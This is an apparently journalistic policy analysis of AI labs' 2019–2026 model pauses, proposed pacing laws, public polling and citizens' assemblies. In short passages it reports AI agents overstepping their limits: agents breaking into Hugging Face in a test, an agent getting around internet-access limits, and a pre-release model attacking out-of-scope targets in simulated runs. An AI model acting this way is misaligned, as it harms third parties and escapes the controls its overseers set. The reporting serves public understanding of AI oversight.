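No American regulator can make an AI company wait, so companies have decided for themselves when to hold a model back. OpenAI held one back in 2019, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did so repeatedly in 2026. The table covers the main episodes and a 2023 call for a pause.

| Episode | What the company held back | For how long | What would end the wait | Who checked |
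|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Larger versions of the model | Nearly nine months | Little sign of misuse | University partners, without a veto |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Nothing | No pause took place | Shared safety rules | Nobody |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | General release | February to June | Better safeguards against misuse | Selected users and testers |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | General release, then its full hacking abilities | About four weeks for the first users | Stricter security controls | OpenAI, with some British government tests |
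| OpenAI's August pause, 2026 | Some training | Two weeks or more | Stronger security | OpenAI; outsiders investigated the incident behind it |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | Training, testing and tool use for its best models | No fixed period | Confidence in new safeguards | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Planned October release | No fixed period | No published test | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Start of training | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | Anthropic, with outside evaluators on its premises |

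### GPT-2 and the 2023 letter

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it. At first it published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

During those months, researchers at several universities studied how convincing people found the model's writing and whether software could recognise it. OpenAI also looked for misuse, and by November it reported no strong evidence of any. The delay may have helped, or the model may never have been very dangerous. In August, six months into OpenAI's nearly nine-month delay, two researchers at Brown University published their own version of the largest model, which anyone could get. They had built it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

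In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risks, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed that labs and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but no major lab stopped, and Musk launched his own AI company that July.

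Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too poor at deceiving people or acting on their own to be worth studying for those dangers. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. The objection is reasonable if the pause was meant to give safety researchers time. But lawmakers might still have used that time, because the EU was deciding that year how its AI Act should treat general-purpose models.

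### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had Mythos Preview by February 2026 and announced it in April. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so Anthropic first gave it to organisations that could fix the flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, included about a dozen large companies, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic planned to release models of this kind widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block dangerous requests.

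Finding flaws turned out to be faster than fixing them. When Anthropic announced the programme, developers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, although many had only just heard about them. Mozilla moved quickly, and the version of its Firefox browser released later in April fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified. But Mozilla has paid security engineers, and Firefox normally updates itself. A hospital running an old database may have neither advantage, so Mozilla's success is weak evidence of how many ordinary organisations were ready by June.

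Defenders also had less than four months before others could use similar abilities. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release in late April, though with safeguards against misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found it about as capable as Mythos Preview on hacking tasks. The defenders' head start also depended on keeping others out, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, says an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

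Tech Trenches quotes Amodei, who wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay.

### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's safety policy has a "Critical" level for the most dangerous abilities. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. It began giving the model to selected organisations two days later and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers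 can use the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

The steps were only days apart, which is enough time to notice a broken safeguard but not to learn how the model affects users. The main protection was therefore the limit on what most people could do with Astra. The public also didn't learn some of the test results until 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reported that a pre-release version attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29% of simulated runs when testers switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards.

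OpenAI has paused training after security failures. In July its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI stopped one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and published their findings, but OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training.

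In September another agent got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and moved engineers to work on securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI also restricted experimental models' internet access and built an emergency stop system called Control Room, according to Nakanune.ru's *OpenAI призвала ограничить развитие "сверхразумного" ИИ* (2026).

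Researchers' safety concerns also led OpenAI to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Giving it to trusted users first would not have solved this, because even a careful user could give it a harmless task and get a dangerous result.

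### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would start pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

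According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. The company is also reviewing its training data and the simulated tasks it uses in training to improve the model's behaviour (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)).

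While Anthropic delays training a future model, it is continuing smaller research projects, which Amodei admits will recover some of the lost time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. But it still released Claude Opus 5.5 to customers ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

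Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original November date or see when training starts. Anthropic's investor prospectus, filed in October, is some evidence that the delay is real, because it already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" and a company can face legal trouble for false statements in a prospectus. Outsiders still cannot tell from it whether the safety work was good enough.

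Evaluators inside the company could help with that. METR spent August to October at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If so, a six-week delay now gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. However, Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative. thezvi, a blogger who supports embedded evaluators, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

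#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also announced an experiment in which, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research can go ahead. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one, and to give people time to study each new model before it contributes to the next. Amodei wants a law requiring a pause of 60 to 90 days.

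The effect depends on how quickly companies can build successors. Suppose nobody can work on the next model until the wait is over.

| Time to build a successor | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 104 days | 150 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 90 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 67 days |

A 14-day wait makes the cycle only 16% longer if building a successor takes three months, but three times as long if it takes a week. A fixed wait therefore slows development only slightly at today's speeds, and would slow it more if AI takes over the work of building AI, the situation Amodei fears. The effect would be smaller than the table suggests, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait.

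Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, and a method that helps people control a model may also make it more useful. Tech Trenches notes that the company has not promised to publish a record of how it uses new models during the 14 days.

### The calls for common rules

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number of signatories later passed 1,200. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to slow AI development, but it did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories wrote that companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

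OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording and told reporters he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Critics quoted by The AI Daily Brief asked why companies wanted the government to stop work that they could stop themselves. One answer, from the theory of racing, is that a company that stops alone may lose its market without making the world much safer.

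Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. In comments that appear in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he argues that the danger is now great enough that a lab should stop even if its rivals don't, and that doing so would make it easier for others to follow. Senator Bernie Sanders asked the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause immediately, and reminded them that their companies had promised to stop under dangerous conditions.

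#### From Amodei's September essay to his proposed law

Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how far a group of agents could go beyond its instructions. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for research before models became critically dangerous, and said the public also needed time to deliberate.

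Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits, and that the United States seek cooperation with China. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei acknowledged that laws can take a long time and wanted companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

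Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), from 30 November, sets out five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks before starting to train it, before using it internally and before releasing it.
2. The government or licensed outsiders would test models and audit companies, and officials could block unacceptable ones.
3. Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
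4. Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. Officials could stop a company from training or deploying a model above a certain level of ability without matching safeguards.

The new plan goes much further than the law he proposed in June, which was mainly about testing models before release. It would let the government intervene while a model was still in training or in use only inside the company. States could generally pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal rules could still be sued for negligence.

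#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI published a response, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. For the first, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

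OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability a model gives to each correct next word, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Models actually predict fragments of words. Companies split text into fragments differently and use different test texts, so their scores are hard to compare. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits this problem and says perplexity also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

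OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei would give those powers to the government, while OpenAI relies on common standards among companies. Both say that restraint puts a company at a disadvantage when there are no common rules. OpenAI refers to the "real competitive cost" of its September pause and says it doesn't know whether other labs follow comparable safety standards.

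### How much time one company can buy

A company can keep its own model private but can't stop others from building something similar. Withholding a model therefore delays public access to its abilities only until the company releases it or a comparable open-weight model appears, whichever comes first. If the open-weight model appears after four months, withholding the original for ten months delays access by only four. After that, anyone can download an equivalent, probably with weaker safeguards.

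Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test scores into one index, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A reasonable rough estimate is therefore that withholding a finished model gains at most four months. GPT-2 was not far from this, as a public rival appeared after six months.

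The ceiling is only approximate, because index scores may not match a model's abilities. An open-weight model can catch up on common tests while remaining much worse at a difficult skill such as finding new software flaws. The estimates also compare release dates. If a company finishes a model in February and releases it in June, and an open-weight equivalent appears in October, the measured lag is four months. But the company had its model eight months before everyone else could download an equivalent, so a longer delay might have been useful.

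Withholding a model can also lengthen the lag, because some developers train their models on the answers of a more capable one, a method called distillation that requires access to that model. Other rivals may not need this help. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on hacking tasks within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, so even a four-month estimate of the lag can be too optimistic when another leading lab is close behind.

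The ceiling does not apply when a company pauses to prevent its own accidents. If its agents keep escaping its controls, turning them off prevents accidents at that company for as long as they stay off, whatever its rivals do. The ceiling also does not apply if all the companies that could catch up agree to wait.

How much a delay in training matters depends on how close the nearest competitor is. WPXI reports Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese rivals seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay equals about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one.

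### Objections to pacing by companies

Opponents of slowing down usually cite competition with China. Amodei replies that America can protect its lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft and distillation of its models. He also argues that slowing recursive self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is plausible for a single six-week delay, but repeated delays are riskier. Three 75-day waits would total more than seven months, though companies could do other work during them.

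Competition among domestic companies is more immediate than competition from abroad. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an anonymous post on Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose not to release what they developed (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). If he is right, pauses in release could leave the public knowing less about the most advanced AI systems while companies continue to improve them.

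#### Self-interest and broken promises

Critics also suspect Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford tests and evaluators, and can wait out delays, more easily than a smaller lab trying to catch up. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, adds that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but little about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's warnings have often come around the time of product launches or fundraising, though it admits it can't prove that the timing was deliberate.

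The economist Alex Tabarrok argues, according to UA.News, that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and mostly out of sight, while the argument over AI rules is public and most people distrust the industry. This makes it less likely that a company could quietly write the rules for its own benefit. But Anthropic had also privately promoted a draft bill in Congress, which leaked in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to stop a model, and only when there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on subjects such as incident reporting. Anthropic then said it would revise the part about state laws. The leak gave the public a chance to object, as Tabarrok would expect, but without it Congress might have seen only Anthropic's preferred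 version.

A rule that benefits Anthropic can also protect the public, so the company's motive does not determine whether the proposal is good. Motives matter more for promises that nobody can enforce. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions before using a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in 2025 without having fully defined the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the old policy. In 2026 it also dropped a broader promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The company can change the 14-day wait just as easily.

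Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, but this may have had little to do with the essay, because index funds had to buy the newly listed shares that day.

#### Antitrust law

A company can pause its own work without breaking competition law, but agreeing with rivals to pause might break it. Altman says OpenAI doesn't need to wait for a legal exemption to work on safety. That is true of improving security or having evaluators in its offices, but a joint timetable with rivals for training new models might need an exemption.

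The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve some voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Companies could then share safety information, pay for independent tests and coordinate delays. Limiting the protection to these activities would partly answer Khan's objection to an exemption, but officials would still have to make sure the companies didn't use their meetings to divide the market.

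#### Lost benefits and lost experience

Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a future AI system would save a million lives a year, a six-week delay in introducing it would mean about 115,000 more deaths. That would be a strong argument against delay unless the extra time prevented something worse.

A training delay would probably do much less harm than that, since people can keep using existing models and new drugs still have to go through trials. Many supporters of pacing also want AI to improve quickly. Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, imagines a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Companies would lose some of the most extreme acceleration and any benefits that depended on it.

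Delaying releases may also deprive people of experience with AI. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that releasing gradually more powerful models lets people and governments adapt while the stakes are fairly low. If companies keep developing models but release them less often, each release may be a bigger shock. Delaying training avoids this problem because people can keep learning from the current models. Amodei considers those models an excellent source of evidence for safety research. But safety researchers can study an unreleased model inside a company, while teachers and employers usually have to wait for its release.

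### Did legislators or the public use the time?

These companies were waiting for better safeguards, fewer security weaknesses or evidence that misuse was rare before they ended their pauses. These are sensible conditions, but engineers can meet them without involving the public. None of the companies made the end of a pause depend on a law, a public hearing or a decision by voters.

GPT-2's staged release gave researchers nine months to study machine-written text, but legislators passed no law on it in that time. The 2023 letter gave legislators no time, although it probably helped draw attention to AI. Mythos Preview had a clearer effect on politics. Amodei cited its abilities in June when he called for stronger regulation, and members of Congress were drafting their own AI bills that month. They may have learned from the announcement that such a model existed, but there is little sign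 that they used the delay in its release to pass anything.

The White House and six technology companies signed an accord on safety audits during OpenAI's September pause, nine days after the incident that led to it. But the companies had already been discussing common standards, and the accord was voluntary. The incidents probably attracted more attention than the pause did. Sanders, for example, wrote his letter because of the failures and demanded the pause afterwards.

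A six-week delay is very short compared with the roughly four years American agencies often need to write a rule. It could still give a committee time to question a company about its test results, especially if the company published them at the start. But Anthropic's delay began around the November elections and could end in January, just as the new Congress meets, so the next model may already be in training before a committee holds its first hearing on Amodei's proposals.

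## Surveys and citizens' panels on the pace of AI

Pollsters have asked Americans how fast AI should go, though no company asked voters when to end a pause. In six national polls in 2026, more than half of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five of these polls, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the sixth, from the Pew Research Center.

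| Poll and dates in 2026 | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI in the US is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly |
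| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether US companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep going or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% move faster |
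| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

Poll results depend heavily on wording. Quinnipiac found 77% in favour of stopping or slowing, while CBS found only 55% about a week earlier. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to slow down and implied that the delay would end, and the CBS question did neither. News may also explain part of the gap, because OpenAI's September pause became public around the time of Quinnipiac's interviews.

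Opinion has also become more partisan. In a YouGov (2026) poll in late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By October the figures were 82% and 59%. Between the two polls, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. The October poll covered only registered voters, so the two samples are not quite comparable.

Americans increasingly use the technology they want to slow. Pew found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. But 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lack confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. This complicates the argument that a slowdown would give democratic institutions time to act, since many people who want the slowdown doubt that the government would use the time well. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) finds wide agreement that regulation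 is urgent but little agreement on what should come first or who should be responsible.

American opinion on AI is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of Americans feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and that concern is lower in many of 24 other countries. In Pew's 2025 international survey, the share who were more concerned than excited ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in Italy and the United States. The question measured concern, so the result doesn't show whether South Koreans want AI to move faster.

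### When the question mentions a cost

None of the six questions mentioned anything people might lose if AI slowed down. Gallup came closer in April and May 2025, when it asked 3,128 American adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose to keep the rules, and 9% chose faster development. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites a similar result as evidence that the public would accept slower development, and notes that almost 80% of Republicans agree. But slower development is hardly a loss to people who already think AI is moving too fast.

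In a 2025 Axios Harris poll that mentioned a more concrete loss, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other option was to go quickly and make mistakes, so the wording implied that going slowly prevents mistakes. Whether it does is much of what people disagree about. "Breakthroughs" is also vague, and people might answer differently if they had to imagine a cancer treatment reaching a relative two years late.

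The possible drawback of slowing AI that politicians mention most is losing to China. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June said it was extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI, and another 34% called it somewhat important. In February, 63% had told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. If opinion did not change much in between, at least 40% of Americans think both that AI is advancing too quickly and that US leadership is at least somewhat important. Pew did not ask them whether they would rather give up a slower pace or the US lead. Their answer may depend on which country they think is ahead; 36% of Americans named China and 12% named the United States.

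The groups that care most about leading in AI are not the ones that most want to slow down. Leading was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans but 34% of Democrats, and to 56% of people aged 65 and over but 26% of those under 30.

Six polls with different wording found a preference for slowing down, which makes it hard to dismiss. But many respondents may never have considered the question before, so the polls cannot show that this preference is an informed judgement. They also can't show what people would give up for a slowdown, because respondents lose nothing by telling a pollster that companies should slow down. A better test would split the sample at random into three groups and tell one that Chinese companies would catch up, another that new medicines would arrive later, and the third nothing. The differences between the groups' answers would show how much support depends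 on leaving out these drawbacks.

### What voters said in November 2026

Hickok and Rotenberg cite an NBC exit poll in which 56% of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 76% opposed a new data centre in their community. The first figure does not mean that AI decided the election, because voters could give several issues the same importance and the question combined AI with data centres. CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes the result largely to the economy and disapproval of Trump, and Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important issue.

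Data centre votes are in one way better evidence than polls, because voters who block a data centre may give up construction jobs and tax revenue. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 40 of 41 restrictive measures passed, including a ban on construction in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. Hickok and Rotenberg count 46 out of 47. The lists may differ in what they include, since one of the 41 was a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage.

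But people can oppose a data centre without having a view on the pace of AI. In an August survey of 1,000 adults described in the same article, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. A company could satisfy many of the others by building elsewhere, which would barely slow AI.

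### What AI researchers prefer

AI researchers are much less united than the public. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. By contrast, 2% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too slowly.

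The researchers answered in late 2023, before AI agents had broken into another company's systems, so their views may have changed. The July 2026 employee letter on pacing suggests that some views did change, but its signers volunteered, so they are not a representative sample.

In a 2022 survey of almost 2,200 AI researchers, which its organisers described in The Conversation, 76% said society was not ready for AI's potential effects. Some of them may have wanted better preparation instead of slower research.

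### How a citizens' panel works

Deliberation tries to find out what people would think if they had time and good information. The two main forms are the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, and the citizens' assembly. They share most of these steps:

1. Organisers invite people at random. They might write to 10,000 households, hear back from 400 people who are willing to come, and choose 100 who match the population in age, sex, education and region.
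2. Members receive briefing materials that experts on different sides have checked for balance.
3. They discuss the subject in small groups. A trained moderator tries to stop anyone from dominating.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to experts who disagree with one another.
5. In a deliberative poll, members answer privately the same questions they answered before the event. Organisers can compare the changes with those in a group that did not take part. In a citizens' assembly, members write recommendations and vote on them.

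A deliberative poll may need only a weekend, while an assembly usually meets over several months. Next Big Idea Club's *What If We Fired All the Politicians?* explains that organisers pay assembly members and cover costs such as childcare, so poorer people and parents can attend. Even so, the 400 volunteers in the example may be more interested in politics than the 9,600 people who did not come, and matching them by age and education does not correct for that.

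The older model for technology is the Danish consensus conference. From 1987, the Danish Board of Technology, a body created by Parliament, brought together about 15 laypeople for each conference. They spent two weekends learning about a technology and choosing their questions and experts. They then questioned the experts in public for a few days, wrote a report and presented it to politicians and journalists. The Board did not try to make the panels statistically representative of the country, since 15 people are far too few.

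The reports sometimes changed policy. After the first conference, on gene technology, Parliament kept genetic engineering of animals out of a national research programme. After another, on treating food with radiation, it allowed the treatment only for dried spices. Members of Parliament were already considering both subjects when the reports arrived. The Cambridge review board on recombinant DNA had the same advantage, because the city was waiting for its advice. The Danish Board lost its government funding in 2011 and continued as a private foundation.

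### Panels on AI

During its presidency of the EU Council in early 2024, Belgium invited 60 randomly selected residents to discuss AI over three weekends. They wrote nine messages for European leaders. EU negotiators had already settled the main terms of the AI Act, the most important law on the subject, in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence it.

AI companies have held larger exercises, several of which Landemore reviews in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In 2022, Meta and Stanford University held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. They then held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 participants. At the end of the first forum, majorities accepted that chatbots could sound human or draw on a user's past conversations, provided users knew. Meta helped choose the subject,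 and participants advised it on how to design its products, not on whether to build them more slowly.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public views on AI. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who advised the programme, complains that it never grew to match the company's reach. Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model. The resulting model was less biased in some respects than Anthropic's standard one. But a small internal team, with help from a few outside experts, wrote the new set of principles that Anthropic published in January 2026.

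These projects show that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly and that companies can learn from what they say. They provide little evidence of what people think about the pace of AI, because the organisers mostly asked how systems should behave. Each sponsor was also free to ignore the answers.

### Landemore's proposal

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang, propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes after a hare only for fear that another hunter will. Similarly, they argue, companies and countries would prefer a shared slowdown but do not trust their rivals to keep to it.

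On this view, the solution is to reassure rivals that everyone is slowing down, which requires a way to check and an observer they all trust. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the checking. But the companies engage them and define the risks they look for, so a rival government has little reason to trust their reports. A panel of ordinary people from around the world might be more credible.

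The stag hunt applies only under some beliefs about the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the risk is low, labs race whatever their rivals do. A government that considers the danger exaggerated will therefore prefer to race, even if a witness confirms that others are holding back.

#### Who would accept its decisions?

Random selection gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, which no election for a world body does. But if a 100-member assembly reflected the world's population, India would have about 18 seats, China 17 and the United States four. Americans who want their country to lead in AI might not accept a limit set by such a body. Members from authoritarian countries would also need protection before they could contradict their governments.

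Voters also cannot remove panel members who make a bad decision. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* criticizes Landemore's wider plan to replace elected politicians with randomly selected citizens for "wringing the democracy out" of democracy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to temporary panels and should study lasting publics. This matters for pacing because a slowdown would need people to defend it long after a panel had disbanded.

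Landemore answers concerns about representation by saying that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. That is a fair defence of starting with an imperfect process, but those constitutions came with governments that could enforce and amend them.

#### Could it decide in time?

Landemore concedes in an earlier essay that the ideal process, with meetings in as many countries as possible, would take years that the world may not have. She suggests three stages instead. First, chatbots would consult a very large number of people and produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Later, national assemblies and a final global one would revise or replace it.

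Existing assemblies give some idea of how long the last stage would take. France's climate convention had 150 members, cost more than €5 million and took about nine months to produce 149 proposals, many of which the government later weakened or dropped. Ireland's assembly first met in October 2016, and its work led to the abortion referendum of May 2018. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it would double about twice during the French process and almost five times during the Irish one. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* claims that randomly selected panels can reconvene fast enough to keep up with technology, but reconvening an existing panel is much easier than organising the first one.

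An assembly might not need to keep up with AI if it had the right task. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept. The AI Futures Project proposed a risk limit that requires this kind of judgement, because somebody has to choose the acceptable monthly chance of a catastrophe. An assembly could choose the number every year or two, and a technical body could apply it to each new model.

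#### Who would enforce them?

Enforcement is the proposal's greatest weakness. Landemore compares the first essay's global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce and many governments violate. A country that refused to take part might lose its reputation, its place in joint safety research or its supply of advanced chips. But the United States controls much of the chip supply, so withholding chips from it would require its own cooperation.

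Neither the American nor the Chinese government, the two that matter most, seems eager to cooperate. *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (Eunews, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering". Assembly members would also depend on evaluators to tell them what was happening inside the labs. If a Chinese or American lab refused access, the assembly could report the refusal but not what the lab was hiding.

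National governments could avoid some of these problems by holding their own assemblies and promising a vote on the recommendations. Ireland's politicians did this with abortion, an issue many of them had preferred to avoid. A national assembly could not slow AI in another country, but the legislature in its own country could act on its recommendations.

### Can AI make deliberation faster?

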